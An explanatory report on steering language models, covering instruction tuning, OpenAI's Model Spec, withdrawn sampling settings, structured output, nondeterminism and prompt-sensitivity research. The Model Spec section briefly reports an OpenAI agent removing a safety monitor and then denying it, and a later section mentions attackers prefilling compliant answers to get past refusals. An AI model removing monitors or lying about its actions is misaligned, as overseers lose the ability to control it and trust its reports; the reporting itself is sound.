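Tuning can also make a model's probabilities less trustworthy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 70%. Sorensen and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by the probability the model had assigned. They measured the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. When Gemma predicted how individuals would answer an opinion survey, the average gap was 1.5 percentage points for the base version and 22 for the tuned one. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 42% to 40%, but the tuned version was far too confident.

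Calibration was worse after tuning in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. But Llama's tuned version was better calibrated than its base version on four of five datasets, so the effect seems to depend on how a company trains the model.

The drawback of instruction tuning most relevant to steering concerns in-context steerability, which Sorensen and colleagues define as a model's ability to change its output distribution to fit new information in the prompt. If a user supplies several of their own emails and asks for another in the same style, the model has to set aside its usual way of writing emails. This differs from using examples to show which familiar task the user wants, such as translation.

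The researchers gave each model a task description and a series of examples, such as one person's answers to survey questions, and had it predict the next answer. They tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and used the best result, so a poor choice of format is unlikely to explain the results. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot responses a person would prefer, which is close to what companies train these models on. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

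Sorensen and colleagues did not establish the cause. One of their hypotheses is that tuning gives a model strong tendencies that a few examples cannot override. Another is that the training relies too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer. Either would mean that tuning makes a model more responsive to explicit requests and less responsive to evidence about an unfamiliar person or style. They tested only fairly small models, so their results do not show how strong the effect is in the leading commercial ones.

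Sorensen and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on descriptions followed by many different valid outputs, including the varied answers of real people. Given only a description, the resulting models produced an average of 36.7 different correct answers, three times as many as ordinary tuned models. They usually matched the base models at adapting to examples and sometimes did better, but they often ignored precise requirements such as "In five words". The researchers suggest that giving the best single response and covering the full range of responses may fundamentally conflict, and that users may need different models for each.

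### From instructions to intentions

Later training addressed some of InstructGPT's weaknesses. Human rankings are a slow and imprecise way to teach a model to write exactly three sentences. A program can count the sentences and reward the model only if the number is right. It can also test code by running it. Developers now use such rewards alongside human feedback. These rewards work only for requirements that a program can check, so they can't be used to judge whether a condolence letter is tactful.

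InstructGPT also had no built-in ranking of the people giving it instructions. Companies have since trained models to give system prompts priority over users' messages. OpenAI describes the intended order in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI sets the limits, developers instruct the model within those limits, and users can give instructions within the limits set by both.

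OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says its models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" because they now take more consequential actions. It wants them to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. Instructions are ordinarily still the clearest signal of what people want, but the model should also consider other evidence. That evidence includes earlier conversations and stored memories, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

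*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the new Spec warns against two opposite errors. The first is following instructions only literally, which fails in cases the user did not foresee. The second occurs when a model "privately decides" what someone really wants and so replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user asks for help with an angry email that they may regret, the model can point this out, but it should not treat its guess about their later feelings as a decision they have already made. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every reasonable reading or ask for clarification.

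Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI was already aiming to serve people's intentions in 2022, when it asked its contractors to infer what each prompt's writer wanted. The treatment of harmful requests has changed more. InstructGPT usually complied with them because its training put helpfulness to the user first, whereas the Spec sets boundaries that neither developers nor users can remove.

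OpenAI also dropped most of the Spec's detailed rules about style, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. It kept a stronger default that the model should approach questions objectively. Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it should not take a side merely because it expects them to like the answer.

A model that infers the purpose of an instruction may handle a case that the developer forgot to mention. But if its response also depends on memories and earlier conversations, the same instruction can have different effects for different users, and a test without that context may not reveal those differences.

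OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is exploring new training methods to teach them its values. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had reported a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

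## The removal of sampling settings from commercial models

As companies trained models to follow written instructions, they also withdrew most of the decoding settings developers had relied on. Between September 2024 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped letting developers change temperature and top-p on most of their leading models. The change began with reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working, usually called thinking, before the visible answer.

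| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Temperature and top-p fixed at 1 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | Error for any temperature other than 1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Temperature or top-p allowed, but not both |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Error for non-default temperature, top-p or top-k |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Temperature, top-p and top-k ignored; error for prefilled replies |
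| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Temperature, top-p and log-probabilities no longer supported |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Developers told to remove sampling settings and prefilled replies |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Same limits as Opus 4.7, plus an error for forced tool calls |

### What each company refuses

OpenAI's early restrictions caused errors in its own software. In January 2025, MrJarnould reported in *CLI erroneously sends unsupported parameters (temperature/top_p) to the o3-mini model* that OpenAI's command-line tool sent temperature and top_p by default, so requests to the new o3-mini failed. They worked once the user explicitly set both to 1.

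GPT-5 brought the restriction to many more developers. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users found that GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions all rejected the temperature setting. GPT-4.1 and gpt-5-chat-latest, which do not reason before answering, still accepted it. One healthcare developer objected that limiting variation between responses was a way to control clinical risk. Another developer stayed with GPT-4.1 for a storytelling app.

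OpenAI later tied the restriction to reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model does. Users in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, got responses from GPT-5.1 and several later models with temperature at 0 and reasoning turned off. One of them suspected that the service might be accepting the temperature value and then ignoring it, so the successful requests do not prove that the setting had any effect.

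OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, which the service used to return on request. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" level, so they never accept these settings. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, so a developer can give up reasoning to control sampling. Methods such as DExperts can't work through a commercial service that doesn't provide log-probabilities.

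Anthropic first required developers to choose between temperature and top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removed both settings from Opus 4.7. A developer who posted *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7* complained of a "same-day hard cutover" and asked how to replace a temperature of 0. The limits also apply to Opus 5. Anthropic warns that most of its programming libraries still define the old settings, so code that uses those settings can pass its checks and fail only when it sends a request.

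For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the permitted values as a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1. A developer can still exclude the least likely tokens, which together hold at most 1% of the probability, but can't make the output noticeably more predictable. Top-k is not available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings.

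Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash still accepts requests that set a custom temperature but ignores the value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. It returns an error for the frequency and presence penalties, which discourage repeated tokens. Google said at the time that future generations would also return an error for temperature, top-p and top-k. For Gemini 4, Google Cloud instructs developers to remove all of these settings. The instruction covers Argon, released in October 2026, and Carbon, which Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) announced on November 10.

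OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, silently drops the settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. This is harder to notice than an error, so a developer could compare temperatures of 0.2 and 1 there, find no difference in quality, and wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't matter for the task.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware keeps all of these controls, because they have the logits and choose the decoding procedure. One developer made this point on Google's forum, in *Was temperature and topP removal intentional*, and recommended Google's open-weight Gemma models as the most customizable. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still restrict which settings its customers can change.

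### Why the companies did it

Google Cloud's stated reason is that "the model manages its own sampling for optimal results", but it publishes no measurements to support this. When Anthropic removed the settings from Opus 4.7, it recommended guiding the model's behaviour through prompting instead.

Other explanations are inferences. The most plausible concerns long reasoning. Suppose that at each step a model gives 99.9% of the probability to sound tokens and 0.1% to a poor one. At a temperature of 2, the poor token's share rises to about 3%. Over 1,000 tokens, the model would then make about 31 poor choices on average instead of 1, and each can cause errors in the reasoning that follows. This argument is weaker for low temperatures, which would make the poor token rarer. Companies also train these models by reinforcement learning on text sampled at particular settings, so other settings may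 take a model outside the conditions in which it learned to reason.

Providers may also have removed some settings for security reasons. Log-probabilities help competitors copy a model's behaviour, and attackers are known to get round refusals by prefilling the opening of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Neither risk explains why providers removed the temperature setting.

### Prefilled replies and forced tool calls

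Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply, which the model then has to continue. Developers used it to skip introductions or force a format. For example, if the reply already begins with an opening brace, the model is likely to continue in JSON. Prefilling guarantees the opening words but only influences the rest of the reply.

Google and Anthropic now recommend using instructions instead of prefilling the reply. In an example from Google, a developer who used to start the reply with "Translation:" now writes the system prompt "Output only the translation without introductory text." A well-trained model will usually comply, but nothing in the decoding prevents it from adding an introduction.

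Fable 5.2 removes another hard control in the same way. Developers could once force the model to call a particular tool, which is a function in their software, such as one that looks up an order. Anthropic now advises naming the tool in the instructions and, if an application depends on the call, adding a system message that says the call is required and should come first in the response. The model can still skip the call, though a "strict" setting can guarantee that any call it makes has the right form.

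### Effort, verbosity and budgets

The settings that companies added in these years mostly affect how much a model writes. Effort sets how deeply it thinks, on a scale such as low, medium, high, xhigh and max. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced Google's equivalent, thinking_level, as a control on the maximum depth of thinking. OpenAI's verbosity setting adjusts the length of the visible answer. Anthropic's task budget for agents sets a target for the number of tokens in a whole job, including thinking and tool calls.

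| Control | What it governs | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Amount of thinking | Soft |
| Thinking turned off | Whether the model thinks before answering | Hard, on models that allow it |
| Verbosity | Length of the visible answer | Soft |
| Task budget | Tokens used over a whole job | Soft; the model may overrun it |
| Output limit | Total tokens in a response | Hard |
| Structured output | Form of the answer | Hard |

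Developers need soft controls as well because the software enforces an output limit by cutting off the response, whether or not the model has finished. According to AI SDK's *Google*, documentation for a programming toolkit, a lower limit on Gemini 4 does not make the model think less. It can end the response before any answer appears, and the developer still pays for the tokens. A task budget instead lets the model plan its work to fit, but the model might not stop in time.

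The effort setting can override a prompt. Fable 5.1 usually followed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 kept thinking despite such lines at medium effort and above, so Anthropic tells developers to delete them and lower the effort instead. Anthropic gives the opposite advice for controlling the length of the answer. On Opus 5, lower effort reduces thinking but does not reliably shorten the visible response, and Anthropic recommends asking for brevity or a target length in the prompt.

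Higher effort does not always give better results either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns that it can lead to overthinking and unnecessary searches when instructions conflict or the model has no clear point at which to stop. With thinking turned off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the software does not run it.

Verbosity and effort levels have no fixed meaning across models. Low verbosity gives shorter answers on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4, and Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort while Fable 5.2 defaults to high. OpenRouter uses its "verbosity" setting to control effort on Claude.

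None of these settings replaces temperature, which controlled how random a model's choices were. Effort, for example, changes how long a model works on a problem. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tend to repeat the same few answers, and raising the temperature partly helped. A developer who wants 20 different story openings from Fable 5.2 now has to ask for variety in the prompt, perhaps by requesting all 20 in one response so that the model can avoid repeating itself.

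### Structured output

OpenAI kept structured output for GPT-6, and Google recommends it to developers who used prefilling to force JSON. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the type of each. The software converts the schema into a grammar and, at every step, blocks tokens that would violate the grammar by setting their logits to minus infinity.

Suppose an application extracts people's ages from letters, and its schema requires one field, "age", containing a whole number. One letter does not mention the writer's age. The output so far is

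`{"age": `

and the model's probabilities for the next token might be as follows.

| Next token | Without the grammar | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| `"` (to begin "not stated") | 0.60 | 0 |
| `null` (no value) | 0.25 | 0 |
| `34` | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| `41` | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The grammar permits only a number here, so the software removes the first two tokens and rescales the rest. Once the number is complete, a closing brace is the only way to finish the record. The record is always valid, but for this letter the age is always invented. The model had put 85% of the probability on there being no age to report, but the schema didn't allow that answer. Allowing `null` would solve this particular problem, though the model could still misread an age that the letter does give.

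OpenAI compared this method with prompting when it launched the feature in August 2024, in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. On its test of complicated schemas, GPT-4o with structured output matched the schema every time, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand schemas better, which alone brought it to 93%, and the grammar added the last seven points. At 93%, an application that processes 100,000 records a day would still have had thousands of failures daily. The models tested are now two years old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors without a grammar, but OpenAI still advises developers to use structured output instead of describing a schema in the prompt.

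The guarantee doesn't always hold. If a response reaches its output limit halfway through a record, the record is incomplete. Some schemas exceed Google's limits on complexity, and AI SDK lets developers turn the feature off in that case. The model is then told to return JSON, but no schema is enforced. On Fable 5.2, organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured output at all, and Anthropic tells them to check the output in their own code.

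### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

A grammar might also make the answers worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave models the same problems with and without format requirements. On reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic word problems and joining the last letters of several words, accuracy fell when the models had to answer in a fixed format, and stricter formats generally lowered it more. On classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label, JSON often helped.

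Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. A schema that puts the reasoning first avoids this.

Kurt (2024) replied in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. He objected that the structured and unstructured tests had used different prompts, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the format. Using Llama 3 8B and better-matched prompts, he found that structured output scored one to four percentage points higher on three of the reasoning tasks. The margins are small, and Kurt's employer had an interest in the result. But his objection to the prompts is sound, and it and the order of the fields suggest that poor prompts and schemas caused much of the original loss.

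Both sides tested models that reasoned in the visible answer. Current reasoning models do most of their reasoning before the final answer, and the grammar normally applies only to that answer. This should reduce the harm, although a schema with no suitable field can still force a wrong answer, as with the missing age.

### Temperature 0 and identical outputs

Many of the developers who objected to losing temperature had set it to 0 to get the same output every time. This never guaranteed identical outputs in practice, although temperature 0 is in theory greedy decoding, which should always give the same text for the same prompt.

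This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token, so a different order can slightly change the logits. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one scores higher, and therefore the rest of the response.

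Programmers often blamed this variation on graphics processors finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified a different main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. The same request can therefore give different logits depending on how busy the server is, which the developer can't see or control.

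In one test, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It gave 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so the variation was harmless here, but a near tie between a right and a wrong answer could split in the same way.

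He and colleagues then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The change slowed generation, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test on a smaller model. A developer who runs an open-weight model can make this change, but a customer of a commercial service depends on the company to make it.

Temperature 0 was still useful because it removed the much larger variation from random sampling. Google suggests writing explicit rules in the system prompt to make outputs more consistent. Such rules can concentrate the probability on one response, but the model still samples at random. If a prompt raises the probability of the right label to 99%, a model at temperature 1 will still choose another label about once in 100 runs, whereas greedy decoding would almost always choose the right one.

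## The same request in different words

Developers can no longer set the temperature or prefill replies in the leading commercial models, so they depend more on how they word their prompts, and small changes in wording can change the answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs. The model correctly chose dogs when the label above the options was "Answers", but chose chickens when it was "ANSWERS". Researchers have mostly studied this sensitivity with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers.

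### Early measurements

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a method that keeps the words of a prompt and varies the separators, capitalization and spacing. The spread is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. Across 53 tasks and 320 formats, Meta's Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17 percentage points, and on one task the spread was 88 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the median was 6 points and the maximum was 56. These figures compare the best and worst of many formats, so two formats picked at random would usually differ by much less.

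In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions themselves. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reports that they ran over 6.5 million test cases on 20 models and 39 tasks. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a comparison based on one prompt could favour the wrong model. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend averaging over many prompts to measure robustness. Someone choosing a model for a single application should instead compare the scores each model gets with its own best prompt, since the application would use that prompt.

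### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) at Meta tested newer models in *Brittlebench*. They took six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GPQA, LogiQA, MathQA and TruthfulQA) and altered the questions in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- Damage to words, such as typos, stray spaces, missing function words like "of", and words split or run together.
- Padding, with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
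- Additions, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrases written by GPT-4o, which changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

None of the changes was supposed to affect the right answer. A judge model checked 2,400 questions with damaged words and found only five that had lost information needed to answer them. But the typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error, a far higher rate than in most people's writing.

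The table shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and the largest drop that any change in each group caused, in percentage points. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Damaged words | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
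| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0 |

Damaged words lowered every model's accuracy by at least 6 points in the worst case. For Opus 4.5, the worst change was random runs of spaces. Typos lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.2. Padding mainly affected the open-weight models. Adding quotation marks halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, while Opus 4.5 did slightly better with added spaces or line breaks.

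Paraphrasing made little difference to any model except GPT-5, and the two Llama 3.1 models improved by about 2 or 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language. This result matters for steering because someone editing a prompt is more likely to paraphrase it than to fill it with typos.

The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it scored below Qwen3 32B even on the original questions, so its results do not show how it performs in normal use. Its 5.7-point drop on paraphrases is also uncertain. When the researchers recalculated it with random selections of the six benchmarks, the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and newer models may be more robust.

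A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, although this includes cases where two nearly tied models swapped places. Combining changes usually did more harm. With Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy by about 45 points.

### Separating wording from difficulty

A model's results vary from question to question because some questions are harder, and also because the same question may succeed in one wording and fail in another. Romanou and colleagues separate these effects by scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then splitting the variance of the scores:

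total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within each question

Suppose a test has two questions, each in four wordings.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model is right six times out of eight, so the overall average is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions' averages, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from the overall average, so their variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The average variance within a question is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds, of the total.

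In *Brittlebench*, wording accounted for about half the variance for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Wording can account for half the variance even when it affects few answers. Suppose a model gets 98 questions out of 100 right in every wording, and the other two right in half of the wordings. Its accuracy is 99% and the total variance is 0.0099, of which wording contributes 0.005, or about half. This may be why wording's share was above half on MMLU, where Romanou and colleagues think many models have reached a similar level of knowledge. The share also depends on how severe the chosen changes are.

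The figures are upper bounds because each model answered each version of a question only once. GPT-5 always samples at a temperature of 1. If it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get about half the versions right even if the wording has no effect, and the calculation will count that variation as an effect of the wording. Opus 4.5 ran at temperature 0, which greatly reduces variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it.

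### How much comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates for each question. The templates differed in their instructions, how they asked for the answer, and details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options.

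A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to record whichever listed option the model gives the highest probability. This can misrepresent what the model would have written. Suppose a model is about to write "The answer is B", and its probabilities for the first word are 95% for "The", 0.2% for "A" and 0.1% for "B". The scoring program records A. With a template that makes the model start with the letter, the program would record B, although the model would have chosen B with either template.

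Hua and colleagues compared this method with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that checked each full response against the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became more stable across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical ranking. On MATH, where the scoring program already accepted equivalent mathematical expressions, the judge made almost no difference.

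Some sensitivity remained with the judge. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation among the same four models was only 0.50. Human annotators also checked 50 questions from each benchmark and found that on 27% of them, the model was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. Average accuracy can hide such changes, because switching templates may correct some answers while making others wrong. With the judge, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly varied across templates, yet the annotators found mixed results on 14% of the ARC questions they checked.

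The objection applies strongly to FormatSpread. Sclar and colleagues scored Llama 2 by comparing probabilities, and GPT-3.5 by checking whether the response began with the exact answer. The objection applies only partly to *Brittlebench*, where the models wrote out their answers and could reason first. But they had to put the final letter inside a special tag, and the program gave no credit for a correct letter anywhere else.

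Unreadable answers probably explain much of the damage from padding. With solved examples in the prompt, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score about 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, so the program was probably failing to find many of the answers. Some of the losses from damaged words may have the same cause. Typos, missing words and stray spaces lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, but by only 2.8 points in a separate analysis that left out questions with unreadable answers. The two analyses also differed in other ways, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole difference.

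The objection does not apply to the programming tests in *Brittlebench*, which ran the code the models wrote. Damaging the words in the prompts cut Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 48% to 2%, mostly because the model copied the damage into its code. It would write something like "i nt" instead of "int", and the program would not run. The logic was often sound, but no fair scoring method could count the code as working.

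Paraphrasing has little effect in either study, apart from the uncertain result for GPT-5. *Flaw or Artifact?* did not test typos or stray spaces, so it gives no reason to dismiss their effects.

### Which models are more sensitive

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open-weight models on five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. Almost all the instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to these differences than their base versions, and larger models were generally less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced sensitivity considerably, while further examples helped less. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary ones, possibly because a change in wording sends the text through different parameters.

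Their measure splits the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, then compares each contribution under two templates. The difference between the two contributions, divided by their average size, is 0 if nothing changed and 2 if the contribution changed sign. In the question about eggs, the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" together fell only from 0.624 to 0.608, which gives 0.03. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, which gives 2. The average over all the important combinations was 1.27 for the most stable model and 1.75 for the least. Most contributions changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same, so this measure can detect instability that has no effect on behaviour.

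Tests of the answers themselves show a less consistent effect of model size. In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B lost about twice as much accuracy as the 70B version, but Qwen3 8B lost more than Qwen3 4B. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 70B was the most robust of eight models, but that three Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes were about equally sensitive. Sadrieh cites a result from Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose with size for the chat versions of Llama 2, from 13 points at 7 billion parameters to 16 at 70 billion.

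A model that is easy to steer should respond strongly to changes in a prompt's meaning and weakly to changes in its form, so low sensitivity is not always a good sign. When given solved examples, GPT-3 did about as well with misleading instructions as with sensible ones.

### What happens inside the model

*ProSA* links sensitivity to confidence. The more probability a model gives to the right answer, the less often a new wording changes the result. Suppose a model picks the more probable of two options, and a rewording lowers the right option's logit by 0.5 relative to the other. If the right option started at 90%, it falls to 85% and the model still picks it. If it started at 55%, it falls to 43% and the model picks the other option. If a solved example makes a model more confident, this would help explain why it also makes the model more robust. Confidence does not explain why the rewording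 shifted the logits.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They studied attention heads, the components of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The output of some heads, when translated into words, described the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt asking for the capital of Japan activated a head whose output corresponded to "cities". When the prompt asked for an antonym, another head's output corresponded to "opposite". Other heads then retrieve the answer, such as "Tokyo".

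The researchers gave the model the same tasks as written instructions and as series of examples. On average, 73% of a task's attention heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Prompts that led to correct answers activated these heads more strongly than prompts that failed. To test whether weak activation caused the failures, the researchers replaced the heads' output in failed prompts with a strengthened average from successful ones, which fixed some of the failures. A poorly worded prompt can therefore give the model too weak a signal about which task to perform, even when the model is able to perform it.

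A prompt can also activate a competing task. One series of examples paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, so that example also fit the task of naming a product's country. This explanation covers only part of the behaviour. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, and most of the tasks needed only a single fact or word.

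In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) take a mathematical approach. At each layer of a network, a prompt produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states that differ by Δh. For small differences, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line near a point, gives the change in the log-probability of the right next token:

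Δ log p ≈ g · Δh

Here g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves in each direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the change:

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The double bars denote length. If the gradient had length 0.01 and the hidden states were 70 apart, the log-probability could change by at most 0.7, enough to double or halve the probability. The change is near zero if the hidden states are almost identical, or if they differ only in directions that do not affect the answer.

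Liu and Chu expected a network to bring inputs with the same meaning closer together, as an image classifier does with pictures of the same kind of object. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts instead grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. When Liu and Chu forced the hidden states to match at one layer, sensitivity fell. In a comparison on open-ended requests, typos moved the hidden states furthest, perhaps because they break words into unfamiliar tokens. Errors in spacing and punctuation came next. Paraphrases had the smallest effect, which fits the small effect of paraphrasing in *Brittlebench*.

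The inequality gives only an upper limit on how far the probability could move, so the actual change may be smaller. The approximation is also least reliable when hidden states are far apart, which is the case it is supposed to explain. The largest model in the study had only 4 billion parameters. It is also useful for a language model to represent different wordings differently, because it may have to quote a request or match its style.

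### Remedies

A developer can ask the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. If three wordings were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because the model is likely to get a hard question wrong in several wordings at once, and three requests cost three times as much. Finding one best wording and using only that is cheaper to run, but the wording that works best for one customer's message may be worse for another's. Sadrieh found that on average 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example.

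Reasoning before answering helps only a little. Romanou and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's answers with and without written reasoning on questions with typos, missing words and stray spaces. Reasoning raised accuracy on the original questions from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the average loss from these errors from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5 rated the reasoning on the damaged questions slightly worse than on the originals. This test prompted the model to reason, and the much longer reasoning of newer models might help more.

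Companies can also train models to be more robust to changes in format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Training on all four formats raised the share of test questions that GLM4 9B, an open-weight model, answered correctly in all four formats from 12.1% to 19.6%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone brought little benefit, so the variety of formats mattered more than the extra practice. Converting only 30% of the training questions often produced most of the gain.

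Part of that gain came from the model solving more questions in at least one format. Among the questions it could solve in at least one format, the share it solved in all four rose by 35% in relative terms, less than the 62% rise in the headline figure. Some of the inconsistency also comes from differences in difficulty between formats rather than sensitivity to wording, since a model can guess a true-or-false answer but has to recall the answer to an open question.

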